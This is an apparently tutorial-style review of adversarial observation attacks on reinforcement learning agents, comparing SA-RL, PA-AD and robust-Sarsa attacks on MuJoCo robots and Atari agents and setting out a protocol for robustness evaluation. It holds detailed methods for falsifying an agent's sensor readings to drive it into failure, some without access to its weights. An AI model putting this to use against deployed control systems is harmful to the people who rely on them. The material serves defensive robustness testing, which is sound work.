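Every entry in the victim's table is correct for its square. The adversary exploits differences between the correct actions for neighbouring squares. Suppose a trap lies to the right of the victim, and the table's entry for the square below is "right". The adversary reports that the victim is in the square below, and the victim steps right into the trap.

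A smoother policy would not solve this problem. If a shift of one square must never change the action, neighbouring squares must always share an action. The policy would then choose the same action everywhere on the grid, and the victim could walk in only one direction.

McMahan and colleagues describe a grid where a better policy does solve the problem. The victim has 20 steps to cross a 10 × 10 grid with lava squares. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and −20 each time it enters lava, and the best policy scores 3. The adversary can falsify the victim's position only in two regions on opposite sides of the grid, but can still force a score of −100. A route between the two regions also scores 3, and the adversary cannot affect a victim that takes it.

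Zhang and colleagues tested a policy with eight internal memory states against their adversary. A solver had computed the policy for that specific adversary, so the policy's near-perfect reward isn't its worst-case return. A new adversary trained against the eight-state policy might do more damage.

Certified training mainly helps with fragile networks, and weak policies may limit how much it helps. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues strengthened SA-PPO's smoothness penalty but did not reach the attacked return of their ATLA victims. At the largest setting, the natural return fell to 1,436, compared with 3,705 for the SA-PPO victim in their main results. On Atari, they think fragile networks are probably the main problem. SA-RL exploits both fragile networks and weak policies, so a tester cannot tell from a low attacked return which one is responsible.

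### Undefended robots, with and without memory

Zhang and colleagues attacked two kinds of ordinary PPO victim on MuJoCo. One has no memory, as Lemma 1 assumes. The other is an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which carries numbers from one step to the next so it can use earlier readings.

In theory, the tester can make the lemma hold for such a victim by adding the victim's memory to the adversary's state. McMahan and colleagues show that this works for any victim that uses a finite stretch of its past, and that the computation remains polynomial in the size of a table listing every possible history. But the table grows quickly, and with 100 possible readings, a victim that remembers the last five has 10¹⁰ possible histories.

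Zhang and colleagues instead gave the adversary an LSTM too, so that it could keep track of what the victim had been shown. They wanted the adversary to be powerful enough, and a memoryless one could not distinguish between moments when the true state was the same but the victim's memory differed.

The table gives average returns over 50 episodes at the usual budgets.

| Task | No memory: natural | No memory: RS | No memory: SA-RL | LSTM: natural | LSTM: RS | LSTM: SA-RL |
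|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 3,060 | 811 | 784 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 2,785 | 1,259 | 1,523 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | 5,609 | 2,899 | −886 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | 5,696 | 1,069 | −513 |

SA-RL gives a lower return than RS against the memoryless victims on every task. The largest differences are on Ant and HalfCheetah, the two robots that stop under RS but run backwards under SA-RL. An evaluation that ended with RS would not have revealed that an adversary can make these victims run backwards.

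On Hopper and Walker2d, SA-RL lowers the return by only another 158 and 250 points. Episodes in these tasks end when the robot falls, so the best attack may be to make it fall early, which RS already does fairly well. SA-RL is more consistent on Hopper, where the returns have a standard deviation of 9 across episodes, compared with 238 under RS.

Memory alone gives little protection. SA-RL reduces the LSTM victim's reward on HalfCheetah to −886, lower than the memoryless victim's. Memory helped on the grid because the solver had computed a policy for use against an adversary. Training an LSTM on unaltered readings does not reward it for learning to check one reading against another.

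### Why "optimal" stands in quotation marks

Sun and colleagues say that an attack has an optimal formulation if, for every environment, victim and budget, any adversary that fully achieves the attack's objective is an optimal adversary. SA-RL meets this definition, and the gradient attacks on single decisions do not. But training may fall well short of the objective. One reason is that a network can only approximate the optimal adversary, which is why Zhang and colleagues use the quotation marks. PPO also estimates its updates from a limited number of episodes, and it improves the adversary in small steps that can end at a mediocre one.

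The shortfall can be large even in a tiny environment. In MountainCar, a car has to build up momentum to get out of a valley. It loses one point per step for at most 200 steps, so the lowest possible return is −200. The observation has two numbers, position and velocity. When Sun and colleagues attacked a DQN victim in this environment, SA-RL reduced its return only to −128, while their own attack, PA-AD, reduced it to −199.45 in the same number of training steps. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task with four numbers in the observation, the two attacks ended at the same return. This is consistent with both having found the optimum, but they could also have stopped at the same suboptimal result.

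RS provides another check, because an optimal adversary does at least as much damage as any allowed adversary, and RS is one. The 2021 paper reports both attacks for seven kinds of victim on four tasks, and in five of the 28 cases the victim's average reward is lower under RS. One of the five is the LSTM victim on Walker2d in the table, where the gap of 264 points is only about 1.5 standard errors. The clearest case is an ATLA victim with memory and a smoothness penalty, also on Walker2d, which averaged 3,239 under RS and 3,663 under SA-RL, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors.

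Four of the five victims have memory, which may make the adversary's task harder. Four of the five were also trained with ATLA, which already uses learned adversaries of this kind. The results can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a tester who has run SA-RL still needs to run the gradient attacks and report the lowest return.

SA-RL is also very sensitive to its training settings. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations against an ordinary PPO victim on Walker2d, varying two learning rates, PPO's clipping threshold and a bonus that keeps the adversary's outputs random for longer. Only one combination brought the victim's average return to between 1,000 and 2,000. Most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to its natural return of 4,472. Random perturbations lowered it to 3,007 in the same paper, so most of the trained adversaries did less damage than noise. A tester who trained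 a single adversary with arbitrary settings would probably have declared the victim robust.

### One output for every number in the observation

The adversary's action is a whole observation, so its network needs one output for each coordinate. That means 11 outputs on Hopper and 111 on Ant, where the victim has only eight motor commands. Atari agents commonly observe a stack of four greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, so an adversary would need 28,224 outputs to attack a victim with at most 18 actions.

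A larger output makes learning harder because PPO explores by varying all the outputs at once and receives a single reward. On Ant, it takes many noisy trials to identify which of the 111 changes hurt the victim's performance. Even an adversary that only pushed each coordinate up or down by the full budget would have 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible perturbations on Hopper and 2¹¹¹, about 2.6 × 10³³, on Ant. A gradient attack computes how every coordinate affects the victim's action with one backward pass through the victim's network. SA-RL doesn't use this information because it treats the victim as a black box.

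The results on Ant are consistent with this explanation. PA-AD, which does use the victim's gradients, later lowered the same victim's return to −2,580, well below the −872 that had looked like a collapse. On Atari, SA-RL barely lowered the scores of undefended victims. The size of the observation can't be the only obstacle, given the result on MountainCar, where the observation is just two numbers.

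One way to shrink the problem is to compress the observation first. Sun and colleagues cite work by Russo and Proutiere, who extract a small set of features from the pixels and train the adversary on those. Choosing the features takes expert knowledge of the task, which a tester may not have. A more general approach uses the victim's actions. On Ant, the adversary's 111 outputs affect the robot only through eight motor commands, so many different perturbations have the same effect.

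## Director-actor attacks: PA-AD

Sun and colleagues introduced PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), an attack that searches over changes to the victim's behaviour instead of changes to its observations. The director is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to choose how the victim's policy should change in each state. The actor, which needs no training, uses gradients to search for an allowed observation that causes this change.

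### Every observation attack is a change of policy

If an adversary ν reports the state s as ν(s), the victim behaves in s as it would normally behave in ν(s). Take a car that brakes with probability 0.9 when an obstacle is 10 metres away and with probability 0.2 at 12 metres. An adversary that adds 2 metres to the reading turns it into a car that brakes with probability 0.2 at 10 metres. Anyone who saw only the true distances and the braking could not tell the attacked car from an unattacked car with a worse policy. In symbols, the attacked victim follows the policy

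(π∘ν)(·|s) = π(·|ν(s))

The budget limits which policies an adversary can produce in this way. The reachable set is

B(π) = {π∘ν : ν(s) differs from s by at most ε in every coordinate, for every s}

The worst-case return is the lowest return of any policy in B(π). This is the same quantity as before, but it separates two questions that SA-RL has to answer together. The first is what return a changed policy gets, which depends only on the environment. The second is which changes are reachable, and only this question involves the victim's network. In PA-AD, the director handles the first question and the actor handles the second.

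Computing B(π) directly would require passing every allowed reading of every state through the network. PA-AD avoids this because the adversary can ignore most of B(π).

### Why the search can stay on the boundary

Suppose a victim can either stay where it is, for a reward of 1, or leave, which ends the episode with no reward. At each step it leaves with probability p = 0.2. Its return V satisfies V = (1 − p)(1 + γV), which gives 2.86 for γ = 0.9. Now suppose the allowed readings can move p to any value between 0.1 and 0.5. The return is 4.74 at p = 0.1, 1.89 at p = 0.3 and 0.91 at p = 0.5. The return always falls as p rises, though not linearly, so the adversary only needs to consider the two ends of the range.

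With more actions, the adversary can shift probability in many directions. Sun and colleagues say that a reachable policy lies on the outermost boundary of B(π) if, in every state, no reachable policy is farther from the victim's own policy in the same direction:

∂B(π) = {π′ ∈ B(π) : there are no s, θ > 0 and π″ ∈ B(π) with π″(·|s) = π′(·|s) + θ[π′(·|s) − π(·|s)]}

Their theorem states that ∂B(π) contains a policy whose return from every starting state is the lowest that any reachable policy can have. This holds for any environment with finitely many states and actions, any fixed victim and any budget.

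The proof uses a result by Dadashi and colleagues. If two policies differ in only one state, and one gradually turns into the other by mixing their action probabilities in that state, the return either changes in one direction throughout or stays constant. Suppose that a worst policy π′ does not lie on the outermost boundary. In some state s, the adversary could then push the policy farther in the same direction, away from the victim's own action probabilities. If this extra push raised the return, moving back to the victim's probabilities in s would lower it. The adversary can restore those probabilities by leaving the reading unchanged, so π′ would not be a worst policy. The extra push therefore lowers the return or leaves it unchanged, and repeating the argument leads to a worst policy on the boundary.

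No such theorem holds for readings. A network's probability of leaving might peak when a sensor is off by half the budget and fall beyond that, so the most damaging reading would lie well inside the allowed range. An attack that searches over readings therefore has to search the interior of that range too.

### The algorithm

Training follows the same loop as SA-RL, but producing the false reading now takes two steps:

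1. The director receives the true state s and outputs either a direction of change or a target action.
2. The actor searches for an allowed reading ŝ that moves the victim's policy as far that way as possible.

The victim then acts on ŝ, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the director with −r as its reward. The director's environment includes both the actor and the victim. The director's output depends on the kind of victim.

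A stochastic victim draws its action from the probabilities π(·|s). For such a victim, the director outputs a direction d with one number per action. Each number lies between −1 and 1, and they add up to zero because any probability that one action gains must come from the others. With three actions, d = (−1, 1, 0) means that probability should move from action 1 to action 2. The actor then has to solve

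maximise ‖π(·|ŝ) − π(·|s)‖ over all ŝ within the budget for which π(·|ŝ) − π(·|s) points in the direction d

If no allowed reading moves the policy in exactly that direction, the only solution is to leave the policy as it is.

A deterministic victim always takes the action with the highest probability, or the highest value in the case of DQN. The director names a target action b, and the actor solves

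maximise π(b|ŝ) − max π(a|ŝ) over all ŝ within the budget

where the inner maximum is over all actions a other than b. If the result is positive, b has overtaken every other action and the victim takes it. For a DQN victim, the probabilities come from a softmax over the action values.

On MuJoCo, the director outputs a target b for the whole set of motor commands, and the actor brings the victim's command as close to it as it can:

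minimise ‖μ(ŝ) − b‖ over all ŝ within the budget

Here μ(ŝ) is the victim's command, or the mean command if the victim adds Gaussian noise. Another version also controls the noise by minimising the KL divergence from the victim's action distribution to a Gaussian centred on the target command b, with a chosen standard deviation σ. A small σ makes the victim follow b more precisely.

The boundary theorem does not extend to motor commands, because an intermediate command is not a mixture of two others. For example, a car may pass a tree on one side with a steering command of 0 and on the other side with 1, but hit it with 0.5. An adversary that always pushed the command as far as possible would make the car miss the tree, whereas a director can set 0.5 as the target.

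### A smaller search

On Atari, an SA-RL adversary needs 28,224 outputs, while PA-AD's director picks one of at most 18 target actions against a deterministic victim. Against a stochastic victim, the director outputs 18 numbers that sum to zero, so only 17 are independent. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also attributes PA-AD's greater efficiency to its smaller search space.

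The reduction applies only to the director's outputs. The director still receives the full state, so on Atari it has to learn to interpret screen images, and Sun and colleagues give it the same kind of image-processing network as a game-playing agent. The reduction is smaller on MuJoCo. On Hopper, for example, the director has three outputs instead of 11.

The search is only useful if the actor can induce what the director chooses. Sun and colleagues tested this on a DQN agent for Pong and on an image classifier with a similar network. They chose a target action or label at random and ran PGD for 100 steps within a budget of 0.005. PGD succeeded every time against the Pong agent, but only 15 per cent of the time against the classifier. They think the training loss is part of the reason. A classifier learns to score the correct label well above all others, whereas DQN only learns accurate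 values, and two actions may have nearly the same value. The budget in this test was 25 times the one they used in their Pong attacks, so success is less certain in those attacks.

### The optimality theorem

Sun and colleagues prove that PA-AD's formulation is optimal in the same sense as SA-RL's. If the director is optimal and the actor solves its problem exactly, the readings they produce reduce the victim's return to its worst case for any environment, victim and budget.

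For a stochastic victim, the result follows from the boundary theorem. Some worst policy lies on the outermost boundary, so in each state it is the farthest reachable policy in some direction. The director can choose that direction, and the actor then finds a reading that produces that policy. For a deterministic victim, if any allowed reading leads to action b, the actor's maximum for b is positive, so the director only has to choose b to induce it. The director can therefore induce every action that any adversary could.

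Four types of attack on single decisions lack an optimal formulation. The first aims to lower the probability of the best action, the second to raise the probability of the worst action, the third to minimise the expected action value, and the fourth to maximise the change in the policy. Sun and colleagues build a small counterexample for each.

An adversary can sometimes reduce the victim's return more by making the victim more likely to take its best action. Suppose that action 1 leads to a second decision and action 2 ends the episode with a reward of 5. At the second decision, the victim gets 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, for an average of 7, so action 1 is its best action. The victim takes action 1 with probability 0.8, and the adversary can shift either probability by 0.2. Lowering 0.9 to 0.7 reduces the average at the second decision to 1. Action 1 is now worse than action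 2, so the adversary should raise the probability of action 1 to 1, for a return of 1. If it lowered that probability to 0.6 instead, the return would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6.

Another counterexample involves a single decision, so planning plays no role. Three actions pay 10, 5 and 0, and the victim takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An attack that raises the probability of the worst action by 0.2 can take that probability from either of the others. The return falls from 6.5 to 4.5 if it comes from the first action and to 5.5 if it comes from the second, but the attack's objective has the same value in both cases. PA-AD's direction d distinguishes the two cases because it specifies which actions lose probability and which gain it.

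### What practice relaxes

The theorem assumes an exact actor and an optimal director, and a real attack has neither. Against a stochastic victim, Sun and colleagues replace the actor's strict condition on direction with a term in its objective, a technique known as Lagrangian relaxation:

maximise ‖π(·|ŝ) − π(·|s)‖ + λ · cos(π(·|ŝ) − π(·|s), d) over all ŝ within the budget

The cosine is 1 when the change points exactly along d and falls towards −1 as it turns away. The weight λ sets how much the actor favours alignment with d over the size of the change. Suppose one reading changes the policy by 0.1 exactly along d, and another changes it by 0.5 with a cosine of 0.7. At λ = 1 the scores are 1.1 and 1.2, so the actor picks the second reading even though the exact problem rules it out. At λ = 5 the scores are 5.1 and 4.0, so it picks the first.

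The default is λ = 1. When Sun and colleagues varied λ between 0.2 and 5, the victim's return stayed between −2,597 and −2,239 on Ant and between 795 and 954 on Walker2d, so the exact value seems to matter little. It is unclear which actor these tests used. Sun and colleagues say that their MuJoCo attacks use the deterministic version, which has no λ, but the results at λ = 1 are identical to their main MuJoCo results.

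The search is also approximate. Against undefended Atari victims, the actor takes a single FGSM step. PGD would be more accurate but takes more computation. Sun and colleagues use 30 PGD steps against Atari victims trained to be robust. A deterministic victim needs no Lagrangian relaxation, but the actor may use a cross-entropy objective, which raises the probability of the target action, instead of maximizing the gap between that action and its closest rival.

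Two details can break an implementation. The printed pseudocode for the FGSM version adds ε times the sign of the perturbation δ to the state, but this should almost certainly be the sign of the gradient. With the relaxed objective, the search needs a small random shift at the start, as MAD's does, because the cosine is undefined at the true state.

Finally, the director trains for a limited number of steps and may settle on a mediocre strategy. Sun and colleagues argue that in large environments, limited training weakens SA-RL much more than an approximate actor weakens PA-AD. They support this by comparing the two attacks after equal amounts of training.

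### Undefended Atari agents

The victims in the Atari comparison are deterministic DQN agents and A2C (advantage actor-critic) agents, which draw each action from learned probabilities. Sun and colleagues trained both adversaries for 5 million frames against DQN and 10 million against A2C, then averaged the victims' scores over 1,000 episodes. The table shows ten of their 13 tests. Its gradient-attack column gives the lowest score under any of the attacks on single decisions.

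| Victim | Game | ε | Natural | Random | Gradient attacks | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN | Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN | RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN | Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| DQN | Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
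| DQN | Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| DQN | Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 26 | 202 | 0 |
| A2C | Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 74 | 353 | 44 |
| A2C | Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | −11 | 20 | −13 |
| A2C | RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 35,851 | 5,410 | 36,550 | 2,773 |

SA-RL does little more damage than random perturbations in any of these games. On Boxing, SA-RL leaves the DQN agent with 94 of its 96 points, while PA-AD leaves it with 19. On Pong, RoadRunner and Tutankham, PA-AD reduces the DQN agent to the lowest possible score. The largest budget in the table, 0.002, is only about half of one brightness step.

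PA-AD gives the lowest score in all 13 tests, but its lead over the best gradient attack varies. For the DQN agent on Seaquest, the lead is 33 points, which is less than one standard error.

These results also give some idea of how much the director contributes. One of the gradient attacks takes a single FGSM step to lower the probability of the victim's preferred action. PA-AD also takes a single FGSM step with the same budget, but towards the director's target. On Boxing, the victim scores 53 under the gradient attack and 19 under PA-AD. On Alien, it scores 819 under the gradient attack and 256 under PA-AD. Since the searches are otherwise so similar, most of the difference probably comes from the choice of target.

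### PA-AD and SA-RL on MuJoCo

PA-AD and SA-RL perform more similarly on MuJoCo, where SA-RL works well. The victims are the ordinary PPO policies from the earlier tests. The attacks use the usual budgets, and each result is based on 50 episodes.

| Task | SA-RL outputs | PA-AD outputs | Return under SA-RL | Return under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 1,086 | 804 |
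| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | −872 | −2,580 |

The difference between PA-AD and SA-RL is largest on Ant, where PA-AD lowers the return by 1,708 points more with the same budget. Ant also has by far the largest observation.

On HalfCheetah, by contrast, SA-RL is stronger by 304 points, more than five standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An optimal director with an exact actor would have pushed the return to −660 or below, so the trained PA-AD attack fell well short of what its formulation allows. The result doesn't show whether the actor or the director caused the shortfall. Likewise, −2,580 is not guaranteed to be the lowest possible return on Ant. A tester with access to the victim's network should run both attacks and keep the lower return for each victim.

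The two columns of returns may come from separate experiments. The SA-RL figures, including their standard deviations, match those Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, so Sun and colleagues probably reused them. Sun and colleagues report the strongest of 50 trained PA-AD adversaries, while Zhang and colleagues report the lowest return from their own search over settings. The comparison is therefore between the best results of two searches, which may not have been equally thorough.

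PA-AD's main advantage for a tester with limited computing time is that more settings produce strong adversaries. Sun and colleagues ran PA-AD on Walker2d with the same 216 settings that had produced only one strong SA-RL adversary. About 10 per cent of the PA-AD adversaries brought the return to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10 per cent to between 1,000 and 2,000. A tester who tried ten of these settings at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting below 2,000 with PA-AD, compared with about 5 per cent with SA-RL. But roughly four in five PA-AD adversaries left the return above 2,000, so a single training run with either attack proves little.

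PA-AD also learns faster than SA-RL. Even before the director is trained, the actor changes the victim's policy a lot, so the attack starts out about as strong as MAD, while an untrained SA-RL adversary behaves like random noise. Sun and colleagues think a similar advantage explains why PA-AD did so much better than SA-RL on MountainCar. Rewards there reveal little about the effect of a single perturbation, and an adversary that tries only large policy changes has less to explore.

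PA-AD takes only 20 to 25 per cent less time to train than SA-RL on Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. The director's network is smaller than SA-RL's, but the actor needs a gradient at every step, and replacing FGSM with many PGD steps could cancel the time saved. SA-RL would be faster to train against a victim with far more actions than numbers in its observation.

PA-AD needs the victim's weights because the actor computes gradients through the victim's network, whereas SA-RL only has to run the victim. Developers testing their own policy have the weights, so Sun and colleagues argue that PA-AD helps defenders more than attackers. An outside tester without the weights could train a substitute policy on the same task, run PA-AD on it and feed the altered observations to the real victim. Sun and colleagues mention this option but did not test it, and the optimality theorem does not cover it.

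The actor needs useful gradients as well as the victim's weights. If the victim's software rounds every reading, for example, the gradients are useless and the actor fails. The director then learns little because its choices barely affect what the victim does. This is another reason to run SA-RL even when the weights are available.

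## Running the evaluation and recognising a weak attack

Because no attack is always the strongest, a full evaluation combines several. It has six steps:

1. Write down the robustness claim in enough detail that someone else could try to refute it.
2. Measure the natural return, then attack the victim with random noise, PGD or MAD, and RS.
3. Train new SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries against this particular victim.
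4. Repeat the RS, SA-RL and PA-AD attacks with many different settings and random seeds.
5. Pick the attack with the lowest average return and run it again on new episodes.
6. Report that return together with the natural return, the spread across episodes and the size of the search.

### Fixing the claim

A tester can't check a claim such as "robust at ε = 0.05" without knowing, among other things, which norm it uses. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents an open-source library for attacking reinforcement learning policies. Its attacks limit the change to each coordinate of the observation (an ℓ∞ bound) when the victim policy has discrete actions, and the Euclidean length of the whole change (an ℓ2 bound) when the actions are continuous. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, the observation has eight numbers, so the per-coordinate limit at ε = 0.05 allows a change of Euclidean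 length up to 0.05 × √8, or about 0.14. This is almost three times what the ℓ2 limit allows at the same ε.

The budget's units matter just as much. Suppose a joint's velocity has a standard deviation of 4 in the simulator's own units. A budget of 0.05 lets the adversary misreport the velocity by 0.2 if it applies after normalisation, but by only 0.05 if it applies before. Papers often give only the number, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2021, so the tester may have to check in the code whether the program adds the perturbation before or after normalisation.

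The claim should also state which steps the adversary may attack, what information it has, and whether the victim samples its actions or always takes the most likely one. The standard tests allow an attack at every step. Andam and colleagues plot returns with sampled actions during training but report results for their final victims with deterministic actions, so the two sets of results measure different policies. An adversary should train against the version of the victim that the claim covers.

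The victim includes everything that processes a reading before the network receives it, such as a smoothing filter, a detector of suspicious inputs or the normaliser. Many training programs normalise readings using a running mean and standard deviation for each sensor. A tester has to freeze these statistics, because otherwise the perturbed readings gradually change them and the policy under test is no longer the trained one.

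Stating a minimum return in advance helps, for example "the average return stays above 3,000". A single allowed adversary that holds the average clearly below 3,000 on new episodes refutes this claim, and the tester can stop there. If the search finds no such adversary, the claim's credibility depends on how thorough the search was.

### Cheap attacks first

Random noise is the baseline that every other attack should beat. MAD and PGD are a quick way to find errors in the set-up before the long training runs.

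A tester without the victim's weights can still use gradients by training a copy of the victim. Zhang and colleagues included one such attack, Snooping, which Inkawhich and colleagues had proposed in 2019. Snooping records the victim's states and actions for 100 episodes and trains an imitator network to reproduce them. It then runs MAD on the imitator and passes the resulting readings to the real victim. Against an ordinary PPO victim on HalfCheetah, Snooping left a return of 1,637, compared with 1,836 for MAD on the victim itself. On Ant, Snooping was much weaker than MAD, leaving a return of 3,668 compared with 1,759.

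RS takes more preparation but belongs in every evaluation. Andam and colleagues attacked 24 victims, one for each combination of eight training methods and three MuJoCo tasks. RS produced the lowest return for 13 of them, SA-RL for eight and PA-AD for three. Some margins were tiny (about one point for one HalfCheetah victim), so the count is only a rough guide to which attack is stronger. Still, RS used only 12 per cent of the computing time. Andam and colleagues had also discarded agents that did badly against a small set of RS attackers, which should have made RS look weaker in the final results.

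### New adversaries for every victim

A tester can save time by reusing an adversary trained against a different victim. The new victim's return against that adversary is still a valid upper bound on its worst-case return, but the bound may be very loose.

The experiments in *Adversarial Policies* show how loose such a bound can be. The attacker controls the victim's opponent instead of the victim's readings. In one game, the victim must run past a blocker to reach a finish line. An adversarial blocker won 87 per cent of games against the original victim. After the researchers trained the victim further against this blocker, the blocker's win rate fell to around 10 per cent.

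The defence would have looked successful if they had stopped there, but they then trained new blockers against the hardened victim, and these won at least as often as the old one had before the hardening. The old blocker had made the victim fall without touching it, while the new ones lay on the ground and tripped it. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, takes this change of tactics as a sign that the hardened victim was more robust, though it may have other undiscovered weaknesses. He recommends testing safety-critical policies by adversarial attack.

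Training a new adversary takes far less computation than training the victim did. The blockers trained for about eight hours on four processor cores, and their 20 million steps were less than 3 per cent of the victims' training.

A defence against observation adversaries can also be fitted to one type of attack. PA-ATLA, for example, trains the victim against PA-AD adversaries. On Hopper, Sun and colleagues found that a PA-ATLA victim kept a return of 2,521 under newly trained PA-AD adversaries but only 1,529 under SA-RL. A tester who used only PA-AD would have overstated the victim's robustness by about 1,000 points.

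### How many settings to try

If a fraction p of all settings produces a strong adversary, n randomly chosen settings include at least one that does with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the rates from the earlier comparison on Walker2d, a 95 per cent chance of finding a strong adversary requires 14 random settings for PA-AD (where about one in five produces one) and about 650 for SA-RL (one in 216). Both rates come from a single undefended victim, and a defended victim may require a longer search.

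Two published evaluations give an idea of the range in practice.

| | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Andam and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RS attackers per victim | 30 | 432 |
| SA-RL adversaries per victim | 100 to 200 | 600 |
| PA-AD adversaries per victim | None | 1,296 |
| Episodes per attacker | 50 | 1,000 |
| Statistic | Mean | Interquartile mean |
| Reported victim | Median of 21 trained agents | Best agent found |

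Zhang and colleagues searched close to settings that had already worked. They started with the learning rates from the victim's training, or from the adversary's if the victim had trained with one, and tried values from 0.3 to 3 times those rates. They also varied whether the learning rate fell during training and how strongly the algorithm rewarded random exploration. In a search this narrow, a couple of hundred adversaries may be a better test than the 1-in-216 rate suggests, but the search would miss any strong adversary that needs a very different learning rate.

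Andam and colleagues used the same wide grid for every victim.

| Attack | What the grid varies | Combinations | Attackers with three seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS | 6 learning rates, 6 smoothness weights λ from 0 to 1, 4 speeds for updating the critic's slow-moving copy | 144 | 432 |
| SA-RL | 5 learning rates for the adversary, 5 for its value network, 2 exploration bonuses, 2 initial spreads of the perturbation, outputs squashed or not | 200 | 600 |
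| PA-AD | 6 learning rates for the director, 6 for its value network, 2 activation functions, 3 exploration bonuses, 2 PPO clipping thresholds | 432 | 1,296 |

The grids contain 776 combinations of settings, and training each one with three random seeds produces 2,328 attackers. The seeds are worth the extra computation because the same settings can produce a strong adversary in one run and a weak one in the next.

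The initial spread of the adversary's outputs can spoil an attack. The SA-RL grid has two options for it, corresponding to standard deviations of about 0.37 and 0.14 for each output. If the program adds these outputs directly to a Hopper observation, where the budget is 0.075, it clips about 84 per cent of the first draws with the larger spread and 58 per cent with the smaller one. Clipping turns many different outputs into the same perturbation, so PPO gets little information about which output was better. An implementation that first multiplies the outputs by ε behaves quite differently with the same settings, so a tester can't simply copy a grid from another program.

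### Computing time

One full sweep takes about 1,382 CPU-hours for one training method on one task: 935 for PA-AD, 275 for SA-RL and 172 for RS. If one CPU-hour means an hour on one core, a 64-core machine would need about 22 hours. For eight methods on three tasks, Andam and colleagues give a total of about 33,168 CPU-hours, which would take the same machine about three weeks. This total excludes the time for training the victims and for the additional attacks they used to choose which agents to report.

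The sweep takes about 24 CPU-minutes per attacker for RS, 28 for SA-RL and 43 for PA-AD. PA-AD was slower than SA-RL here, whereas Sun and colleagues found it faster on most tasks. The difference may be because Sun and colleagues used GPUs and Andam and colleagues used CPUs. The actor may also have taken more gradient steps.

Measuring the trained attackers takes up a large part of the simulation. Training takes about 4.2 billion steps per victim, with 2 million for each SA-RL or PA-AD adversary and 1 million or fewer for each RS critic. Running 2,328 attackers for 1,000 episodes each takes another 2.3 billion if every episode lasts the usual maximum of 1,000 steps. Most of these attackers are clearly too weak to matter, so a tester could save time by first running each for 50 episodes and then testing only the strongest 20 or so for longer.

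### The lowest of many averages

Picking the lowest of many averages introduces its own error, because some averages fall below the true value by chance. Suppose 2,328 attackers are equally strong, and the victim's long-run average reward against each is 2,000, with a standard deviation of 500 between episodes. An average over 50 episodes then has a standard error of 500/√50, or about 71. The lowest of the 2,328 averages is typically about 3.5 standard errors below 2,000, so the tester would report about 1,750.

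The table shows by how much this selection understates the return, again for equally strong attackers and a standard deviation of 500.

| Number of attackers | 50 episodes each | 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 160 | 36 |
| 150 | 190 | 42 |
| 2,328 | 250 | 55 |

The number of episodes affects the error much more than the number of attackers does. Increasing the attackers from 50 to 2,328 raises the error by only about half, while increasing the episodes from 50 to 1,000 cuts it by more than three quarters. The error also grows in proportion to the standard deviation. Several victims in the 2026 evaluation had standard deviations of around 2,000, so the error in an ordinary mean could reach 220 points even with 1,000 episodes. Comparing minimums therefore puts victims with erratic returns at a disadvantage.

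This error is largest when all the attackers are equally strong. If one attacker holds the victim to 500 and all the others leave it above 3,000, the tester will pick the right one every time, and that attacker's average is an unbiased estimate. Real searches fall between these extremes, often with several of the strongest attackers performing about equally well.

The remedy is to run the chosen attacker again on new episodes, which its earlier luck cannot affect, and report only the new average. With 1,000 new episodes and a standard deviation of 500, the standard error is 16, so a 95 per cent interval extends about 31 points either way. The two-stage search uses 50 episodes for each of the 2,328 attackers, 1,000 for each of the best 20 and 1,000 new ones for the winner, or 137,400 in total. Running every attacker for 1,000 episodes would take 2,328,000.

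The correction applies only to luck in the test episodes. If a lucky training run produces an unusually strong adversary, that strength is real, because the adversary will be just as strong when it is tested again. The tester should keep the adversary and publish its weights so that others can check the result.

Selection bias makes the victim look less robust than it is against these attackers, while an incomplete search makes it look more robust than it is. The two errors may partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much, so a tester should remove the selection bias, which takes only a few extra episodes.

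### What the interquartile mean hides

Andam and colleagues summarise each attacker's episodes with an interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the returns and averages the rest. Outliers therefore have little effect on the result, which helps when comparing training algorithms over a handful of runs. In a robustness test this is a serious drawback, because the discarded episodes may be the ones in which the attack worked.

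If a victim earns 5,000 in four episodes out of five and falls over immediately in the fifth, for a return of 0, its mean return is 4,000. Its interquartile mean is 5,000, because all the falls are in the lowest quarter of returns, which that measure discards.

The interquartile mean can also distort the search for the strongest attacker. Suppose attacker A lowers the return of every episode to 4,700, while attacker B reduces one episode in five to zero and leaves the others at 5,000. B is stronger by the mean, which it lowers to 4,000, but seems to have no effect when measured by the interquartile mean. A tester who ranks attackers by interquartile mean will therefore report A's result and discard the attacker that makes the robot fall.

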